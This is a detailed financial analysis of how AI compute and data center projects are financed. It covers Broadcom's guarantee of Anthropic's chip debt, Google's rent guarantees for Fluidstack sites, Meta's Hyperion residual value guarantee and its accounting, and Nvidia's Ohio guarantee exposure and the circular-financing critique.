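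| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Known buyers | Broadcom's guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | banks | yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Apollo's insurer Athene and other institutions | yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | not named | no |

If Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $32 billion, the senior lenders would get back their $30 billion, the junior lenders would get $2 billion, and Broadcom would pay nothing. If the racks sold for only $15 billion, the senior lenders would take all of it, Broadcom would owe them the other $15 billion, and the junior lenders would get nothing.

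Splitting the debt this way lets the vehicle borrow from investors who accept different levels of risk. Insurers want safe debt that matches what they will owe policyholders years from now. With Broadcom's guarantee, the senior tranches reportedly received a private rating in the middle of the investment-grade range. Other investors will accept more risk for 8.5%.

Broadcom guarantees the senior tranches, which wouldn't be very safe otherwise. The equity and the junior debt absorb only the first $5.3 billion of losses, or 15% of the purchase price, and AI hardware could easily lose more than that share of its value in a year. Guaranteeing a dollar of senior debt is also cheaper for Broadcom than guaranteeing a dollar of junior debt, because the junior lenders lose their money before Broadcom pays anything.

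The A2 rate is 2.75 percentage points below the B rate, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as the most the guarantee can be worth to investors, since A2 holders also get their money back first. That is reasonable for the tranches as sold, but investors lent only $4.5 billion without a guarantee. They might have refused to lend all $34.5 billion without one, or wanted more than 8.5% to do so.

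### What Broadcom owes if Anthropic defaults

In a quarterly report, Broadcom (2026) describes its guarantee as a backstop for the customer's lease obligations. Broadcom's exposure grows as racks arrive, shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent, and peaks at $29 billion. The peak is slightly below the $30 billion of senior debt, probably because Anthropic will have repaid some of the first installments before the last racks arrive. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold.

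Press accounts differ about what Broadcom guarantees, as they did about Nvidia's Ohio guarantee. The Paypers, citing the Financial Times, says the guarantee covers interest payments. 董 describes a residual value guarantee on all of A1 and A2. The Next Web (2026) gave the same account as 董 in May, when the planned deal was slightly larger. The accounts are compatible if Broadcom owes the unpaid rent minus whatever the racks bring in, but the contract isn't public.

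Broadcom's likely loss depends on whether the chips lose value faster than Anthropic pays down the debt. Suppose the racks cost $35.3 billion and all arrived at once, and Anthropic's rent repays the senior debt evenly over five years. After two years, $18 billion of that debt would remain. If the racks had lost 30% of their value each year, they would sell for about $17.3 billion and Broadcom would owe $700 million. At 50% a year, they would sell for $8.8 billion and Broadcom would owe $9.2 billion. TPUs may be harder to resell than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies have built software for them, though Google is an obvious buyer.

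### The larger deal in October

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing this way through 2028, for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Broadcom (2026). At the price of the June deal, that would cost about $700 billion.

The next deal for Anthropic, worth $63 billion, came on October 26, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). A new vehicle will buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Three banks are arranging the senior debt, and Broadcom has given a residual value guarantee for the same amount. Blackstone is the only lender committed to the junior debt.

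杨 noted in *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底* that the companies didn't disclose how much of the debt is senior. An early plan for a $60 billion deal included $18 billion of junior debt, or 30%, compared with 13% in June. Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return in US$60 billion AI chip* that Anthropic offered Blackstone a total return of more than 10%. A total return can include fees as well as interest, so it isn't strictly comparable with June's 8.5%. Still, debt without a guarantee seems to have become more expensive for Anthropic even as its revenue rose sharply. Chang attributes the increase to higher financing costs for AI infrastructure generally.

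Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. Under an agreement that took effect on March 31, it will accept up to $42 billion of notes at 9% interest instead of cash rent on chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic adds the interest to the balance each quarter instead of paying it, so $1 billion of unpaid rent becomes a debt of about $1.09 billion after a year. Broadcom goes without the cash from the start, whether or not Anthropic defaults. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026).

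### Google's guarantees of Fluidstack's rent

Google began guaranteeing data center rent in August 2025, ten months before the first chip deal. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that was moving into AI, leased more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity at its Lake Mariner site in western New York to Fluidstack for ten years. Google guaranteed $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's obligations. In return, it received warrants to buy 41 million TeraWulf shares at one cent each, a stake of about 8%, according to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025). Within days, Fluidstack leased another 160 megawatts. Google raised its guarantee to $3.2 billion and received warrants for 32.5 million more shares, bringing its stake to 14% (TeraWulf, 2025).

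Cipher Mining, another bitcoin miner, then leased 168 megawatts at Barber Lake in Texas to Fluidstack for ten years. Fluidstack agreed to pay about $3 billion, and Google guaranteed $1.4 billion of that, according to Davis Polk's *Cipher Mining 168 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack*. Google received warrants for about 5.4% of Cipher. Google also guaranteed $1.3 billion for a 168-megawatt joint venture between TeraWulf and Fluidstack in Abernathy, Texas, which has a 25-year lease, according to Paul, Weiss, TeraWulf's law firm.

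With two later projects, these sites make up the five data centers that Epoch AI links to Anthropic:

| Site | Developer | Computing load | Project debt | Debt per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | TeraWulf and Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
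| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

Lenders apparently lent about as much as Google guaranteed. The debt equals Google's guarantee at Lake Mariner and Abernathy, and Cipher's first bond, for $1.4 billion, matched the guarantee on its first lease. At Lake Mariner and on Cipher's first lease, the guarantee was a little under half of ten years' rent. The proportion is similar in Ohio, although the rent there covers 20 years.

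### Google's choices after a default

The Lake Mariner contract is public in more detail than Nvidia's. If Fluidstack becomes insolvent or misses its rent, Google has 30 days to check the claim. It can then either pay the overdue rent and take over the lease, or let the lease end and pay a termination fee, up to a limit set in a schedule. If Fluidstack has missed payments but isn't insolvent, Google can also delay this choice, as long as it pays the rent that Fluidstack doesn't.

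But Google can't always choose the fee. During the first six years, it must take over the lease unless the installed equipment can use less than half of an agreed amount of power. If Fluidstack failed in the third year with the building full of chips, Google would become the tenant. Nvidia's published terms don't require Nvidia to take over the lease in that situation. Google's obligation may be weaker than it looks, because the takeover agreement gives Google an early termination right on terms that TeraWulf left out of the filing.

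If Google pays the fee, it receives a share of the company that holds the data center. The share equals the fee divided by the total cost of the project, so a $600 million fee on a $1 billion project would buy 60%. The published part of Nvidia's contract doesn't give Nvidia such a share. Google would pay the fee into an account agreed with TeraWulf's lenders, while Nvidia would pay the landlord. Both contracts use the term "Rejection Option" for letting the lease end, so Nvidia's lawyers may have worked from Google's contract or a shared template.

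Google's guarantee also shares the main weakness of Nvidia's, because it takes effect only when the lease begins. To protect TeraWulf's lenders until then, TeraWulf promised to fund the completion of the buildings, and Google pledged its warrants to the lenders. The warrants were probably the weaker protection, since TeraWulf's shares would likely fall if it couldn't finish its largest project.

### What the landlords paid to borrow

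TeraWulf's $3.2 billion of debt pays 7.75% interest, according to Epoch AI, and Cipher's bonds pay 7.125%, according to Davis Polk's *Cipher Compute $1.733 billion notes offerings and data center expansion*. Both rates are well above the 5.75% on the largest tranche of Anthropic's chip debt, even though Google is at least as strong a guarantor as Broadcom. Epoch AI attributes TeraWulf's rate to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support. These factors probably explain most of the difference, though the companies also borrowed at different times.

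TeraWulf's expected income was not much more than its debt payments. Fluidstack's rent at Lake Mariner averages $670 million a year, according to figures from Paul, Weiss. If TeraWulf keeps 85% after running costs, the margin it expected on the first two buildings, it has about $570 million a year for its lenders. Repaying $3.2 billion in equal yearly payments over ten years at 7.75% would take about $470 million a year, for a coverage ratio of only about 1.2. Cipher's bonds fall due in 2030, about halfway through the lease, so it will have to refinance while Fluidstack still owes years of rent.

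The chip and building deals together raised nearly $50 billion, and Epoch AI concludes from them that a shortage of financing is unlikely to hold back AI labs soon. It considers the deals a good test because investors committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue took off. But the $34.5 billion chip deal closed in June, after Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, and investors took only $4.5 billion of the chip debt without a guarantee. The deals are therefore better evidence of investors' willingness to lend to a lab with a strong guarantor than to a lab alone.

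### Comparison with Ohio

| | Ohio | Anthropic's chips (June deal) | Fluidstack's buildings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantor | Nvidia | Broadcom | Google |
| What the guarantee supports | buildings and power | chips and racks | rent on buildings |
| Length of the lease | 20 years | 5 years | 10 years at Lake Mariner and Barber Lake |
| What the guarantor receives | 20 years of exclusivity for its equipment | sales of the equipment that the debt pays for | shares in the developers and space for its chips |
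| Interest rate on the debt | no loan announced | 5.75% on the largest tranche | 7.125% at Barber Lake, 7.75% at Lake Mariner |

Nvidia's guarantee covers the same kind of property as Google's but works more like Broadcom's, because both cover a shortfall in value. A building should hold its value better than a rack of chips, so Nvidia is less likely than Broadcom to face a large shortfall in any one year. But Broadcom's risk mostly disappears within five years, while Nvidia could still owe money in the 2040s. Anthropic's contracts also vary widely in length, with some power contracts running for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

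Broadcom's reward is the most certain, because the lenders' money goes straight to buying its products. It doesn't need exclusivity to make that sale. Nvidia's sales still depend on OpenAI finding the money to buy chips. Google's warrants gave it a share of any rise in the developers' value, regardless of chip sales. Google received those warrants for giving its guarantee, while Nvidia is paying for its shares in SB Energy.

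The Fluidstack buildings are a better guide to borrowing costs in Ohio than the chip deal is, because their lenders, like Ohio's, had to fund construction before the guarantee took effect. On $7 billion of debt for one Ohio building, a rate of 7.75% instead of 5.75% would cost SB Energy an extra $140 million a year. SB Energy could get a lower rate than TeraWulf if lenders value Nvidia's larger guarantee, but it could also get a higher one, since Lake Mariner already had a large grid connection and most of the Ohio buildings still lack a power supply.

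## Meta's residual value guarantee for its Hyperion data center

In October 2025, Meta gave a residual value guarantee that starts at about $28 billion for the Hyperion data center campus in Louisiana. Meta wanted a lease it could leave after four years, but the investors paying for the buildings were lending until 2049. The guarantee protects them if Meta leaves early. Meta didn't need another company's credit to get the lease, since Moody's and S&P rate it six notches above the lowest investment-grade rating.

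### The joint venture and its bonds

A joint venture owns the campus. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%, according to Meta (2025). The two sides agreed to pay their shares of about $27 billion in development costs, which cover the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and received about $3 billion from the venture. Meta manages the construction and the property.

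Blue Owl borrowed most of its share through Beignet Investor, a company set up for the purpose, which issued $27.3 billion of debt, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. That is more than Blue Owl's 80% share of the development costs, which would be about $21.6 billion. Much of the extra money probably goes to interest, which costs about $1.8 billion a year and starts more than three years before the rent does. Equity was only $2.5 billion of the financing, or about 8%, according to PE Insights' *Blue Owl and Meta close record $30bn financing for AI data centre*. Because there is so little equity to absorb losses, the bondholders depend heavily on Meta.

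All the bonds' principal is repaid gradually by the time they mature in 2049, so they don't need to be refinanced. SB Energy will have to refinance the construction loans it needs in Ohio.

S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. Its analysts considered the project fairly risky but thought Meta's backing, including the guarantee, reduced the risk, according to The Information. The guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

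The borrowing was expensive for a company as strong as Meta. The bonds yielded 6.58% at issue (Fortune, 2025), about 2.25 percentage points above US Treasury yields. Later that month, Meta's own bonds due in 2054 traded only 0.94 points above Treasuries, according to PitchBook. On $27.3 billion, that difference adds roughly $360 million a year in interest before any principal is repaid, and Meta bears much of that cost through its rent.

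Meta may have paid more than it had to. The bonds soon traded above 110 cents on the dollar, and the asset manager PIMCO held about $18 billion of them, according to Walter-Warner (2025). A 10% rise on that holding is a gain of $1.8 billion.

### Four years of rent and 20 years of debt

Meta's leases begin in 2029. Each runs for four years, and Meta can renew it for up to 20 years in total. Rent across the campus comes to about $12.31 billion for the first four years, or $3.1 billion a year.

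US data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), attributes today's shorter terms to AI hardware, which typically lasts four to six years. A tenant renewing a lease also has to decide whether to fill the building with new machines, and may not want to commit to that a decade ahead.

Four years of rent repays little of the debt. If Beignet makes equal yearly payments for 20 years from 2029, it will pay about $2.5 billion a year, most of it interest at first. The table shows roughly how much it would still owe each time Meta could leave. The bonds' actual repayment schedule may differ.

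| Meta leaves in | Debt still outstanding |
| --- | --- |
| 2033 | $24 billion |
| 2037 | $20 billion |
| 2041 | $15 billion |
| 2045 | $9 billion |

Without a guarantee, bondholders would need someone else to rent or buy a 2-gigawatt campus in rural Louisiana if Meta left. The guarantee applies to each property if Meta ends or doesn't renew the lease and certain other conditions are met. The guaranteed amounts total about $28 billion at the start and fall over time. The most Meta could owe on a property depends on its fair value when Meta leaves.

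Suppose the guaranteed total has fallen to $25 billion by 2033 and Meta leaves the whole campus. If the campus is worth $18 billion, Meta pays the $7 billion difference, and the campus's value plus Meta's payment covers the $24 billion of debt.

The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operations. Meta's last chance to leave the lease before the bonds mature also comes after 16 years, in 2045. If it renews then, it owes rent until 2049. Bondholders therefore appear to be backed by either Meta's rent or its guarantee for the whole life of the bonds.

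The guaranteed amounts fall over time, but Meta hasn't published the schedule, so it's unclear whether they would always cover the debt. *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unsigned compilation from MTS, reports that Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan found that they stay above the outstanding debt throughout. That would fit the A+ rating, but it is secondhand. Meta also hasn't disclosed how the parties would determine fair value. If they valued the campus at $18 billion and it then sold for $15 billion, bondholders could still lose money.

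### What Meta leaves off its balance sheet

At the end of March 2026, Meta's balance sheet showed Hyperion as an investment worth $2.37 billion and included neither the buildings nor the bonds. Adding the bonds would have increased Meta's long-term debt of $58.75 billion by almost half.

Under US accounting rules, a company must consolidate a venture like this one if it controls the activities that matter most to the venture's economic performance and is exposed to potentially significant gains or losses. Consolidating means including all the venture's assets and debts on the company's own balance sheet. Meta is clearly exposed to losses, but it concluded that the most important activities are finding new tenants and selling buildings, and that it doesn't control those.

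A company applies separate tests to the rent and the guarantee. It counts rent from a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's interprets as a likelihood above 70%. It records a liability for a residual value guarantee in a lease only if a payment is "probable." A payment requires that the lease end and that the property be worth less than the guaranteed amount.

If Meta thought it was 60% likely to renew, for example, it could leave out the later rent because renewal wasn't reasonably certain. It could also leave out the guarantee, because a 40% chance of leaving doesn't make a payment probable. Yet Meta will either keep paying rent or leave and risk having to pay under the guarantee.

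Meta discloses the risk in the notes to its accounts, where it put its maximum exposure at $45.99 billion. That includes the guarantee, the first four years of rent, its existing investment and about $3.3 billion of future funding. Meta is likely to lose much less than the total, because it gets the use of the campus in return for its rent and the guaranteed amounts will have fallen by the time the first leases expire.

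### The dispute over the accounting

Pixel Envy's *Meta's Accounting of Its Louisiana Data Centre 'Strains Credibility'* quotes Jonathan Weil of The Wall Street Journal, who wrote in November 2025 that the outcome looked "too good to be true, and it probably is." Weil doubted that Meta lacked control over a campus built for its own needs. He also questioned the assumptions that Meta might leave after four years and that it was unlikely to pay under the guarantee.

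Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounts but listed the decision not to consolidate the venture as a critical audit matter, a label for judgments that were especially hard to check. The Journal called it a red flag. In *Beyond the hype*, deepquarry and McKenna replied that the label shows only that a judgment was complex and that EY never called the accounting aggressive. They took no position on whether Meta was right. Another auditor could judge a similar deal differently, as IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) pointed out, so other companies can't count on the same treatment.

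The rating agencies disagree too. *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (IFR, 2026) quotes David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at Moody's, as saying that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction." Moody's may therefore add some of the expected rent or guarantee payments to its own measure of Meta's debt. S&P adds nothing for the guarantee, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount.

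S&P, which Beignet hired to rate the bonds, gave the guarantee some weight in that rating but counted it as zero in Meta's debt. It is reasonable to do both, since a payment could be unlikely but still very valuable to bondholders in a bad year. The appraisal is weaker support for leaving the guarantee out of Meta's debt. An appraiser in 2025 couldn't know what an AI campus would be worth in 2033, and the guarantee matters most if the market has fallen by then.

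Meta's accounting seems to fit the rules, and its notes disclose enough for investors to see the exposure. But investors who want to know what Hyperion could cost Meta should count either the later rent or a possible guarantee payment, as Moody's proposes to do.

### Changes in 2026

Meta raised its planned investment in Hyperion to more than $50 billion in July 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*). The joint venture's terms apparently didn't change. Meta's quarterly report later that month, as quoted by Hudson Labs, still listed $27 billion of development costs and a guarantee starting at about $28 billion. The additional investment therefore seems to be outside the original venture.

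Meta used a similar structure for a campus of almost 1 gigawatt in El Paso, Texas. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* that BlackRock was to own 80% and was leading a $12 billion debt sale. Two days later, Prior (2026) reported that Meta faced higher borrowing costs on the deal. Investors were apparently willing to finance this kind of project again, but at a higher price.

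Such guarantees have become common enough to complicate credit analysts' work, according to S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026). S&P also expects each of the six largest cloud and internet companies it covers to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, which means they would take on these guarantees while spending more than their operations bring in.

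### When Meta or Nvidia would have to pay

Meta's guarantee applies if Meta chooses to leave, while Nvidia's applies if OpenAI defaults. Meta therefore has much more control than Nvidia over whether it pays. Its first scheduled chance to leave is in 2033, and it can avoid a payment then by renewing.

The guarantee gives Meta a reason to stay. Suppose again that the guaranteed total is $25 billion in 2033, but the campus is worth only $15 billion. Leaving would cost Meta $10 billion at once. Renewing for four years at the same rent would cost about $12.3 billion, but Meta would keep the use of the campus, and the guaranteed amount would continue to fall. Meta might well renew even if it needed only part of the space. If the campus were worth more than $25 billion, Meta could leave without paying anything. A large payment is likely only if neither Meta nor other companies have much use for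 the campus.

Nvidia could face a claim as early as 2028, and it can't prevent OpenAI from running out of money. That makes Nvidia more likely than Meta to face a claim at a time it didn't choose, possibly early in a lease, when its exposure is near its highest.

Unlike Nvidia, which is guaranteeing OpenAI's lease, Meta is both tenant and guarantor, so Hyperion's bondholders would lose both if it became insolvent. They accept this risk because Meta is so unlikely to fail. It earned $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost as much as the whole guarantee. About 98% of its revenue came from advertising, so it could probably still pay if demand for AI data centers collapsed.

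When an investment-grade tenant backs its own lease this way, the bonds' rating follows the tenant's (Clifford Chance, 2026). Bonds for the Ohio campus can't yet reach investment grade that way. Hyperion's investors also bought bonds before the campus was finished, but Meta was managing construction and had 15 years of data center experience, which SB Energy lacks. Investors in similar bonds for Ohio would probably want a wider spread than Hyperion's 2.25 percentage points.

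## What Nvidia risks, and the charge of circular financing

At its current rate of profit, Nvidia could earn the full $105 billion in less than five months. Its net income was $59.7 billion in the quarter to July (Nvidia, 2026) and $65.3 billion in the next quarter. But the guarantees will last until about 2050, and Nvidia is most likely to have to pay when its profits are much lower.

Nvidia also doesn't keep most of what it earns. At the end of July it had $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities, a little over half the cap, and $33.4 billion of debt, including $25 billion that it borrowed in June. Its operations brought in $74.4 billion of cash in the first half of its fiscal year, but it spent more than that on share buybacks and dividends ($45.3 billion) and stakes in other companies ($42.4 billion).

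Nvidia could stop most of this spending if it needed the money. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October, so a year without buybacks and dividends would free about $112 billion, slightly more than the cap. But in September, a month after the Ohio signing, its board approved another $150 billion of buybacks, and in late October Nvidia still had approval to buy back $227.3 billion of shares. It doesn't have to buy them all, but SB Energy's lenders can't assume Nvidia will still have today's profits if OpenAI defaults in 2033.

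### Nvidia's other promises

The Ohio guarantee is one of Nvidia's many large commitments. The table uses figures from the end of July, plus the guarantees Nvidia signed in August.

| Commitment | Amount | What Nvidia has promised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply and capacity | $279 billion | to buy memory, manufacturing and other inputs for its products |
| Ohio guarantees | $105 billion | to cover lost value and some bills if OpenAI defaults |
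| AI cloud agreements | $36 billion | to pay for cloud capacity that other customers don't use |
| Cloud services | $29 billion | to rent computing for its own research |
| Data center leases for its own use | $25 billion | to pay rent once the buildings open |
| Equity investments | $25 billion | to buy stakes in AI labs and other private companies |
| Data center leases for others | $20 billion | to pay rent unless another company takes over the lease |
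| Capital expenditures | $8 billion | to buy equipment and infrastructure |
| Guarantees for AI cloud companies | $3.5 billion | to cover their data center leases if they default |

About $165 billion of this depends on how Nvidia's customers and partners perform. That sum covers the guarantees, the AI cloud agreements and the leases Nvidia expects to hand over, and the Ohio guarantee accounts for almost two-thirds of it.

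Supply commitments rose to $390 billion by late October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. That figure probably leaves out the $118 billion of guarantees, because Nvidia's other commitments came to $422 billion in July and supply commitments alone then rose by $111 billion, for a total of $533 billion. Including the guarantees would bring Shilov's figure to about $658 billion.

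Nvidia's September 2025 agreement with CoreWeave shows how the AI cloud agreements work. Through April 2032, Nvidia has to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't rent out. The companies put the initial value of the order at $6.3 billion. Nvidia's newer agreements let the cloud companies take capacity from Nvidia and sell it to another customer at a better price. Nvidia therefore pays more when there is a surplus of computing capacity than when it is scarce.

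The leases that Nvidia expects to reassign carry a similar risk. They run for about 15 years and should start in Nvidia's fiscal years 2028 and 2029. If no customer has taken the space by then, Nvidia will be the tenant. Its older guarantees for cloud companies are small by comparison, and those companies have put $712 million in escrow, which would cover a fifth of the maximum Nvidia could owe.

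In August, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) counted $581 billion of commitments and investments by Nvidia, including $101 billion of equity in companies that buy its chips. Such totals show how much Nvidia has staked on AI, but they combine shares it has already paid for with guarantees it may never have to pay on. The supply commitments are firmer than the guarantees and nearly four times as large as the Ohio cap, though Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of them.

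### How the guarantee appears in the accounts

In the notes to its accounts, Nvidia lists the $105 billion as part of its "maximum gross exposure." It doesn't count the sum as debt, because it owes nothing under the guarantee unless OpenAI defaults.

US accounting rules generally require a company to record a liability when it issues a guarantee, equal to roughly the fee an outsider would charge to take it on. If, for example, an outsider would charge $1 billion to guarantee one Ohio building for up to $11.7 billion, Nvidia would record a $1 billion liability and disclose the $11.7 billion in the notes. If OpenAI then defaulted and the building looked likely to sell for $3 billion less than its guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia would raise the liability to $3 billion and reduce its profit by the extra $2 billion before paying the landlord anything.

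Nvidia treats its older guarantees for cloud companies as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone defaults. It estimates their value each quarter and records any change as a gain or loss. In July their value was too small to matter. If Nvidia treats the Ohio guarantees the same way, a decline in OpenAI's credit would reduce Nvidia's reported profit even if OpenAI was still paying its rent. If it doesn't, the liability would depend on Nvidia's expected losses and might change more slowly. Either way, the balance sheet shows only a small part of what Nvidia could owe, so the notes to the financial statements are more useful for judging the risk.

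### What happens if everything falls at once

Nvidia would lose far more if OpenAI failed in a general slump than if OpenAI lost its customers to rivals. In a slump, Nvidia's own profits would also be lower when claims on the guarantee arrived.

The table compares the two cases using invented numbers. Both assume that all nine buildings are open and that the guaranteed minimum values add up to the full $105 billion. In the slump, Nvidia's revenue falls to half its October-quarter level and its gross margin falls from about 75% to 60%.

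| | OpenAI fails alone | OpenAI fails in a slump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value recovered from new tenants or buyers | $95 billion | $42 billion |
| Nvidia pays | $10 billion | $63 billion |
| OpenAI repays | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Nvidia's net loss | $8 billion | $60 billion |
| Nvidia's profit per quarter | $65 billion | $21 billion |
| Time needed to earn back the loss | under two weeks | almost nine months |

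The loss in the slump is more than seven times as large, but Nvidia would take over 20 times as long to earn it back. Nvidia would still survive this version of a slump if the guarantee were its only problem.

A payout on the guarantee wouldn't be Nvidia's only loss. In July it owned about $99 billion of shares and other stakes in companies, many of them AI businesses, and a 60% fall in their value would cost it about as much as the guarantee. Much of this couldn't be sold quickly to pay a claim, because lock-up agreements restricted the sale of $36.9 billion of the publicly traded shares and more than half of the total was in private companies. Nvidia would also have to pay for unused cloud capacity and for supplies it no longer needed.

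The timing of these obligations gives Nvidia some protection. Of the $279 billion in supply commitments in July, $267 billion falls due by January 2029, when at most the first few Ohio buildings will have opened. A slump in 2027 would therefore leave Nvidia with unwanted supplies but no claims from Ohio. By 2031, when a slump could bring claims on all nine buildings, Nvidia would have finished paying for nearly all of today's orders, though it will probably have placed new ones.

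Nvidia's dependence on companies like OpenAI is growing. In August, Kress expected AI labs to contribute about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year, according to Fortune (2026). Her estimate for 2026 was 15% of data center revenue. The two figures may be based on different definitions of the labs or the business, but if they are comparable, a slump at the labs would take a larger share of Nvidia's sales each year.

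### What OpenAI's promise to repay is worth

OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia is most valuable if OpenAI is solvent but wants to abandon a building. OpenAI would then owe Nvidia the full shortfall, so leaving would save it much less than it would without the promise.

If OpenAI went bankrupt, Nvidia would probably have an ordinary unsecured claim, unless the unpublished letter agreement gives it collateral. The claim could also be smaller than the amount Nvidia had paid. Bankruptcy law disallows a guarantor's claim for reimbursement to the extent that it disallows the original creditor's claim, so a court could apply the limit on a landlord's claim, three years' rent, to Nvidia's claim too.

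Suppose Nvidia pays SB Energy $5 billion for lost value in the earlier example of the 472-megawatt building. If a court limited Nvidia's claim to three years' rent, about $3.5 billion, and OpenAI's unsecured creditors received 20% of what they were owed, Nvidia would recover $700 million, or 14% of its payment. Its $30 billion investment in OpenAI would probably be worth nothing, because shareholders are paid only after all the creditors.

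### What limits the loss

The contract caps what Nvidia can owe, and its exposure grows only as buildings open. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), Kress said in November that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computers are under way. So by the time Nvidia is guaranteeing a finished building, OpenAI should have begun buying chips for it, and Nvidia should have made its first sale or be close to it.

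The exposure should then decline as OpenAI pays its rent. If three buildings opened in each of 2028, 2029 and 2030, and each guaranteed value fell evenly to zero over 20 years, Nvidia would have about $100 billion at risk at the end of 2030 and $47 billion at the end of 2040. A default would cost Nvidia the most in the early 2030s. The actual guaranteed values could fall more slowly at first.

Nvidia's choice of remedy helps most in a short slump, because it can wait up to a year before deciding, and rents or sale prices might recover in that time. In a longer slump, either a lease or a sale would bring a low price. Nvidia could also take over a building and use it, since it already rents computing for its own research. It might manage this with one or two buildings, but filling all nine would require 1.5 million processors and enough work for them.

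### Nvidia's own credit

Nvidia was one of the strongest corporate borrowers before it gave the guarantee. Moody's and S&P both rated it in the double-A range, and the ten-year bonds it issued in June 2026 pay 4.95% interest.

A harsh test of Nvidia's credit is to treat the whole $105 billion guarantee as if it were already debt. With the $33.4 billion of bonds, Nvidia would then owe about $138 billion. That is less than the $195 billion of operating profit it made in the first nine months of its fiscal year, and few companies could take on that much debt and say the same. But those profits came during a boom. In the assumed slump, Nvidia would make about $100 billion of operating profit a year, and paying off the same debt would take more than 16 months of it.

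Rating agencies may add much less than $105 billion to Nvidia's debt. S&P added nothing to Meta's debt for Hyperion, and its reasons could help Nvidia too once there are buildings in Ohio to appraise, though Nvidia, unlike Meta, depends on another company's ability to pay. Agencies also consider how a company uses its cash, so very large buybacks could eventually hurt Nvidia's rating more than the guarantee does.

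Even the larger $250 billion proposal didn't change Morningstar's estimate of Nvidia's fair value. Kress told investors in August that "our risk is limited," according to Fortune. She argued that Nvidia's platform was "fungible and durable", so other customers could use it if a partner changed its plans. In November, after replacing Jensen Huang as interim chief executive, she said the company would stay selective about future financing, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). If she is still in charge when Nvidia decides whether to back the other eight Ohio buildings, she will have a say in that decision.

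Nvidia can probably afford the guarantee even in a bad slump, but whether it should need to give one to sell chips is a separate question.

### The charge of circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier funds or guarantees its own customers. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the AI industry of this in November 2025, nine months before the Ohio signing. He argued that real demand from end users was very small and that suppliers were funding almost all customers. He also argued that technology companies were spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, which made their profits look larger.

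He criticizes the funding on two grounds. First, if Nvidia gives a customer money and the customer spends it on Nvidia's chips, the sale is little evidence that anyone else wants them. Second, when customers fail, a supplier that funded them loses money on its investments or guarantees as well as losing sales.

The evidence for the claim about sales is mixed, but Burry's "almost all" is hard to defend. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on stakes in other companies in the six months to July, equal to 24% of its revenue. Even if all that money had come back as chip orders, about three-quarters of the revenue would have come from elsewhere. A company can also borrow against new equity, though, so a dollar from Nvidia might support several dollars of orders. The largest cloud companies, which Nvidia mostly doesn't fund, provided $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion data center revenue in the October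 quarter.

Kress said in August that about half of the data center business comes from customers other than these giants (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). That supports Nvidia's argument that it has many kinds of customer, but it also gives the critics some support, because this half includes the AI cloud companies that Nvidia helps to finance. In the October quarter, sales to AI clouds, industry and other enterprises grew 195% from a year earlier, compared with about 70% for the largest cloud companies.

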